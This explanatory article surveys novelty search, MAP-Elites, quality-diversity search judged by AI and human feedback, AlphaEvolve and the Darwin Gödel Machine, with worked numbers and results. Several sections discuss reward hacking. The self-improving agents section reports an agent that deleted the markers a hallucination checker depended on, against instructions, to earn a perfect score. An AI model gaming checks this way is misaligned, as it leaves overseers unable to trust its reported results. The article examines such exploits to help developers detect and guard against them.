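In the main experiment, a neural network steered a simulated robot through a maze within a fixed time. An evolutionary algorithm altered the networks, starting with small ones and gradually adding connections. The conventional version selected robots by their straight-line distance from the goal at the finish, so a dead end next to the goal earned a high score. Novelty search ignored the goal's location and scored each robot by the average squared distance from its finishing point to the k nearest others. With k = 3, a robot whose nearest neighbours finished 1, 2 and 2 units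 away gets a novelty of 3, while one whose neighbours finished 5, 6 and 7 units away gets about 37.

The table shows how many of 40 runs produced a robot that reached the goal.

| Selection | Easier maze | Harder maze |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 | 39 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 | 3 |
| Random | 21 | 4 |

(A later passage in the same work gives 4 successful runs instead of 3 for closeness in the harder maze.) In the harder maze, selecting for closeness to the goal worked no better than selecting at random. Each failed run used 250,000 evaluations, so restarting until a run succeeded would have taken over 3 million on average, compared with about 42,000 for novelty search. In the easier maze, novelty search needed a third as many evaluations as selecting for closeness.

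Lehman and Stanley also evolved controllers for a two-legged robot. Novelty search at first rewards falling over in new ways, but these soon run out, and then a robot has to stay upright to do anything new. Over 50 runs, the robots from novelty search walked 4.0 metres on average, and those selected for distance walked 2.9. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) later tested novelty search in more deceptive mazes. In the hardest maze, it succeeded in 48 of 100 runs, and objective search succeeded in none.

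### When ignoring the objective helps

Novelty search depended on the maze's outer walls. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of them, robots could earn novelty forever by wandering off in slightly different directions. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, and objective search in 2.

The search worked with both very detailed and very coarse descriptions of behaviour. Recording 200 positions along the robot's route (400 numbers) did not noticeably slow the search. Lehman and Stanley think this is because the algorithm tries simple networks first, and these cannot produce most of the possible routes. When they divided the maze into a grid of 16 squares and treated all finishing points in a square as identical, the search took about three times as long but still usually succeeded.

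Describing each robot only by its distance from the goal reduced performance much further, and the search solved the harder maze in 11 of 40 runs. Robots at opposite ends of the maze count as identical under this description if they are equally far from the goal, so the search may discard a robot on the correct route because another robot in a dead end is at the same distance.

The space of possible text has no boundary, like a maze without outer walls. A model can always write another irrelevant sentence that nobody has written before, so a search for novel text needs an added limit. Lehman and Stanley suggest requiring every candidate to meet a minimum standard before its novelty counts. Developers can similarly restrict a diversity bonus to correct answers.

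The maze experiments also had a reliable test of success, because the program could check whether a robot had finished within five units of the goal. Closeness to the goal was a poor guide during the search, but it was at least highest at the goal itself. In the earlier landscape with three peaks, the proxy is highest at the false peak. Novelty search would cross the valleys and visit all three peaks, but choosing the one with the highest proxy score would still lead to the false peak.

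Stopping a search at the first success doesn't help if the test for success is flawed. Suppose a search can produce 1,000 different behaviours, of which 2 solve the problem and 10 pass the test without solving it. If the search tries them in random order, the first one to pass is an exploit 83% of the time. Novelty search can therefore replace a misleading reward as the guide for the search, but it still needs an accurate test of the results.

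### MAP-Elites

Novelty search has no reason to improve a behaviour once it has found it. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, add this pressure without making every candidate compete with every other. The user chooses a score and a few features, such as a robot's height and weight, and divides the range of each feature into intervals. This gives a grid in which every cell holds at most one solution. After filling some cells with random solutions, the algorithm repeats four steps:

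1. Pick a solution at random from the occupied cells.
2. Make an altered copy of it.
3. Measure the copy's score and features.
4. Put the copy in the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or its occupant has a lower score. Otherwise discard the copy.

For example, a developer might collect explanations of why the sky is blue and sort them by length (short, medium or long) and by whether they use an analogy. The grid then has six cells. The first five candidates might be these:

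| Candidate | Cell | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short, no analogy | 0.5 | Fills an empty cell |
| 2 | Long, analogy | 0.6 | Fills an empty cell |
| 3, altered from 1 | Medium, no analogy | 0.3 | Fills an empty cell |
| 4, altered from 2 | Long, analogy | 0.4 | Discarded |
| 5, altered from 3 | Short, no analogy | 0.8 | Replaces candidate 1 |

The archive now holds candidates 2, 3 and 5. A search that kept only the highest-scoring candidate would have discarded candidate 3 and never reached candidate 5, the best so far. Mouret and Clune argue that such detours through other cells are why the method often finds a better overall solution than a search aimed only at the top score. As evidence, they cite an experiment in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for each cell than separate searches did. Their paper was an early draft, and they warned that its experimental data were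 preliminary.

The grid doesn't guarantee that every kind of solution exists or that the search will find it. Its size also grows quickly with the number of features. With ten intervals per feature, two features give 100 cells and six give a million.

### An archive under a flawed score

Evolutionary searches exploited flawed scores long before developers trained reward models on human preferences. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collected first-hand accounts from researchers whose evolving programs exposed unknown bugs or found ways around what the researchers intended.

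An archive limits the damage because a solution can replace only solutions with the same features. Suppose the modest, good and false peaks fall into three different cells. Annealing that cools slowly enough ends at the false peak, but MAP-Elites keeps all three however long it runs, so a person can check them and choose the good one. If the good and false peaks share a cell, though, the false one permanently replaces the good one because it scores higher. The features therefore have to separate good solutions from exploits, which is hard to arrange before anyone knows what the exploits look like.

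Some exploits also work in any cell. If a reward model overrates answers that cite an invented study, the citation can appear in short or long answers, with or without an analogy. Suppose an archive has 100 full cells, one of which contains this exploit, and each altered copy keeps the citation, lands in a random cell and replaces any answer there that lacks it. The exploit then reaches half the cells after about 500 iterations and all of them after about 1,000. The archive would still look diverse by its own measure because the 100 answers would differ in length and style.

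Even without a shared exploit, choosing the highest score in each cell favors candidates whose scores are too high by chance. Suppose 10,000 equally good candidates are divided evenly among 100 cells, and their scores have independent Gaussian errors. The winner in each cell is the best of 100, so its score is too high by about 2.5 standard deviations of the error on average. The best of all 10,000 would be too high by about 3.9. Dividing the candidates into cells therefore makes each winner's score less inflated, but it gives the developers 100 inflated scores instead of one.

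The main protection comes from someone reading the archive. A policy that has collapsed onto one exploit produces a single kind of answer, which may look plausible by itself. In a grid, the reader can see the same invented study in dozens of otherwise different answers. If exploits fill 10 of the 100 cells, a random sample of 20 cells includes at least one exploit about 90% of the time, and checking the whole archive takes only 100 labels.

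Removing an exploit after the search leaves its cell empty, because the standard algorithm has discarded the legitimate answer that the exploit replaced. Developers who expect a flawed score could keep several past answers for each cell, then correct the score and rerank them without repeating the search.

### Language models as judges of quality and variety

A program can measure a story's length but can't determine whether it is a romance, so *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) uses language models for nearly every part of MAP-Elites. One model writes a new text, given a few existing ones as examples, and another evaluates it. The quality score comes from the probability the second model assigns to "yes" when asked whether the text is a good one on the requested topic. Its answer to a similar question about a feature, such as whether an opinion is positive or negative, determines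 the text's place in the grid.

The researchers tried this on opinions about eating vegetables and on short stories about a spy and a politician. They sorted the stories by genre, from romance to horror, and by ending, from happy to tragic. Each method ran for 2,000 iterations with five random seeds. One of the four baselines used the same judge but kept the 100 highest-quality texts even if they were similar.

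They compared methods by adding up the highest quality score in each cell. In the blue sky example, this total is 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.7. Their method covered more of the grid with high-quality texts than the baselines did. That result alone is only weak evidence of what readers would think of the texts, since the same model was used to guide the search and to measure its success.

The researchers therefore asked people to rate a selection of the finished texts and assign each to a category. They calculated a second total from those answers, which a search can't raise by filling cells that people would not tell apart. People and the model agreed reasonably well overall. However, the texts came from only one of each method's five runs, the one with the median total, so the study does not show how much human ratings vary between runs.

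People and the AI model disagreed about how different two texts were. Equal steps in the model's score did not correspond to equal changes in how a text read, so a grid with equal intervals did not match people's sense of variety. The researchers made the intervals narrower near the two ends of the scale and chose the boundaries by reading the generated texts. This corrected the spacing, but it would not have corrected the order if the model had ranked texts wrongly.

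The researchers saw more reward hacking when they used scores from pretrained surrogate models instead of a language model's answers to judge solutions. Errors in measuring features, unlike errors in measuring quality, can hide gaps in the archive. If the judge calls a sad romance a horror story, the archive can appear complete while containing two romances and no horror.

### Learning what people find different

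In the AI-feedback experiments, the researchers still had to decide that genre and ending were the features that mattered. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, learn the features instead. They show a person three solutions and ask whether the second or the third is more like the first. A network learns to place each solution at a point z in a space with few dimensions, so that similar solutions are close together. If the person says that solution 2 is the more similar one, training reduces

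max{0, m + D(z₁, z₂) − D(z₁, z₃)}

where D is distance and m is a margin. Suppose m = 1, the distance from 1 to 2 is 2.0, and the distance from 1 to 3 is 2.5. The loss is 0.5, even though the order is right, because training continues until solution 3 is farther away by the whole margin. The dimensions of this space then serve as the features of the MAP-Elites grid.

The space must have few dimensions, because solutions compete only when they fall in the same cell. Ding and colleagues mention an image-similarity model that uses 512 dimensions. Splitting each dimension in half would create about 10¹⁵⁴ cells, so almost no two solutions would ever share a cell and compete. Compressing the space also forces the network to keep only what best predicts people's judgements.

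People first judge random solutions, which tend to be poor, and the features that distinguish poor solutions from one another may not distinguish good ones. As the search goes on, Ding and colleagues therefore collect new judgements on solutions from the archive, update the network and sort the existing solutions into a new grid. Developers retrain reward models for the same reason.

They tested the method on a robot arm, maze navigation and image generation. It did significantly better than methods that derive features from the data without human input, and on the arm and maze tasks it matched features designed by hand. In image generation, which had no correct set of features to compare with, it produced more varied pictures and users preferred the results. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) proposes a similar method and reports features that match people's requirements better than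 those learned from the data alone.

A learned measure of difference can waste a place in the archive by putting two nearly identical solutions in separate cells. It can also make the more serious error of putting two very different solutions in the same cell. The algorithm then deletes the one with the lower score, which may be the better solution if the score is flawed. Asking people how similar solutions are does not fix the score, because a person can correctly say that two exploits look different. Developers need separate judgements to correct the score.

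### Evolving programs with AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind, uses this kind of search to rewrite programs. Its language models propose edits that are more likely to make sense than the random changes of older evolutionary algorithms. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the user typically supplies the evaluator that scores each new version.

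AlphaEvolve can keep its population varied by using MAP-Elites or an island model, in which groups of programs evolve separately and occasionally exchange members. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), these techniques balance the evaluator's score against differences in properties such as program length and complexity. These properties are easy to measure but only loosely related to how a program works. Adding a few hundred useless lines to a program could move it to a different MAP-Elites cell even though it still relies on the same trick.

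The approach is strongest where a program can verify a solution. For a packing problem, the evaluator can check that no shapes overlap and measure the space they fill, so even a surprising arrangement that passes is valid. Users still have to write down every requirement. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, which reported that the system often hacks its rewards, also describes experts who spent many months finding the hidden constraints and scoring rules that led to valid solutions. Many of these became clear only after the experts had seen early results. A varied set of invalid programs can help, because each may reveal a different missing requirement.

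Several open systems now use the same design. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which combines islands with open-weight language models, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmark problems. With equal budgets, it also outperformed two other open systems, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on six of nine. The comparison with the open systems is fairer because the researchers could not run AlphaEvolve under the same conditions.

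### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, used an archive to evolve the coding agent itself. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Their system instead tests each change on coding benchmarks. The underlying language model stays fixed, and the agent modifies the code around it, such as the editing tools and the procedure for choosing between several attempts.

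In each iteration, the system picks an agent from the archive. The agent studies records of its own failures, proposes one new feature and adds it to its own code. The new version joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. High-scoring agents are more likely to become parents, but their chances fall as they produce more offspring. If the weight were the score divided by one plus the number of offspring, an agent with a 50% score and nine offspring would get a weight of 5, while one with a 30% score and one offspring would get 15. The rule serves the same purpose as a bandit algorithm's bonus for rarely tried options.

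The system ran for 80 iterations. The starting agent solved 20% of the tasks on SWE-bench, which consists of real software problems, and 14% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The table shows the best agent from the full method and from three reduced versions.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the highest-scoring agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
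| The starting agent writes every modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always modifies the latest agent, with no archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

A score based on 200 tasks has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the 27-point advantage on SWE-bench over the version without an archive is clear. The 10-point advantage over always modifying the best agent is less certain, but it fits the winning agent's history, in which two ancestors scored lower than their own parents.

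The Polyglot results also show the optimizer's curse. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search but 30.7% on the full benchmark, while the starting agent scored about 14% on both. The improvement was real but shrank from 24 points to 16.5. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the improvements carried over to other benchmarks and models. The agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which it had never seen, and it raised a newer language model's SWE-bench score from 19.0% to 59.5%. Improvements from the Polyglot run added only about one point when the researchers switched to other models.

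### Objective hacking in the archive

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix a fault in its language model. During long tasks, the model sometimes wrote that it had run a tool when it had not, and invented the output. The researchers marked genuine tool use in the agent's records and wrote a checker that used those markers to detect invented results. Scores were averaged over three tasks, with a maximum of 2.0.

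After 150 iterations, the highest-scoring agent had a perfect 2.0 and was only two modifications away from the starting agent. It had removed the markers that the checker used for detection, despite an instruction to leave them alone, without solving the problem. The second-highest agent scored 1.67 and had actually reduced the invented results, for instance by deleting claims about tools that had not run.

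A search that kept only the top scorer would have returned the exploit. The archive also kept the honest agent and a record of every change that led to both, so the researchers could see what had happened. The archive alone did not identify the exploit, because the score ranked the wrong agent first. Zhang and colleagues had also hidden the checker's code from the agents. They report that objective hacking was more frequent when the agents could see the code, so hiding it helped but did not prevent the exploit.

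### Later self-improving systems

More recent systems change how the search chooses parents or what it can modify. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley–Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by its clade (a biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants). Suppose agent A scores 40% and its descendants average 42%, while agent B scores 35% and its descendants average 50%. Selecting by individual score favours A, but B looks like the better source of further improvements.

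This corrects a weakness in the original method, since an agent that scores well on today's tasks won't necessarily produce better agents. But it could also direct more of the search to a branch with an inherited exploit. If B's descendants all score well because they removed the markers a checker depends on, they would raise the clade's average and draw the search further into that branch. Developers would need to inspect a few members of a successful clade before letting the search concentrate on it.

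In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents could not change the rules for maintaining the archive or choosing parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that a later system, Hyperagents, also makes the procedure for modifying agents editable, and that its improvements extend across several domains. Giving a system control over more of its own code can speed up its search, but also gives it more ways to affect its score. The agent that removed the markers never saw the checker but changed the records that the checker read, so developers have to protect those records as well as the scoring program.
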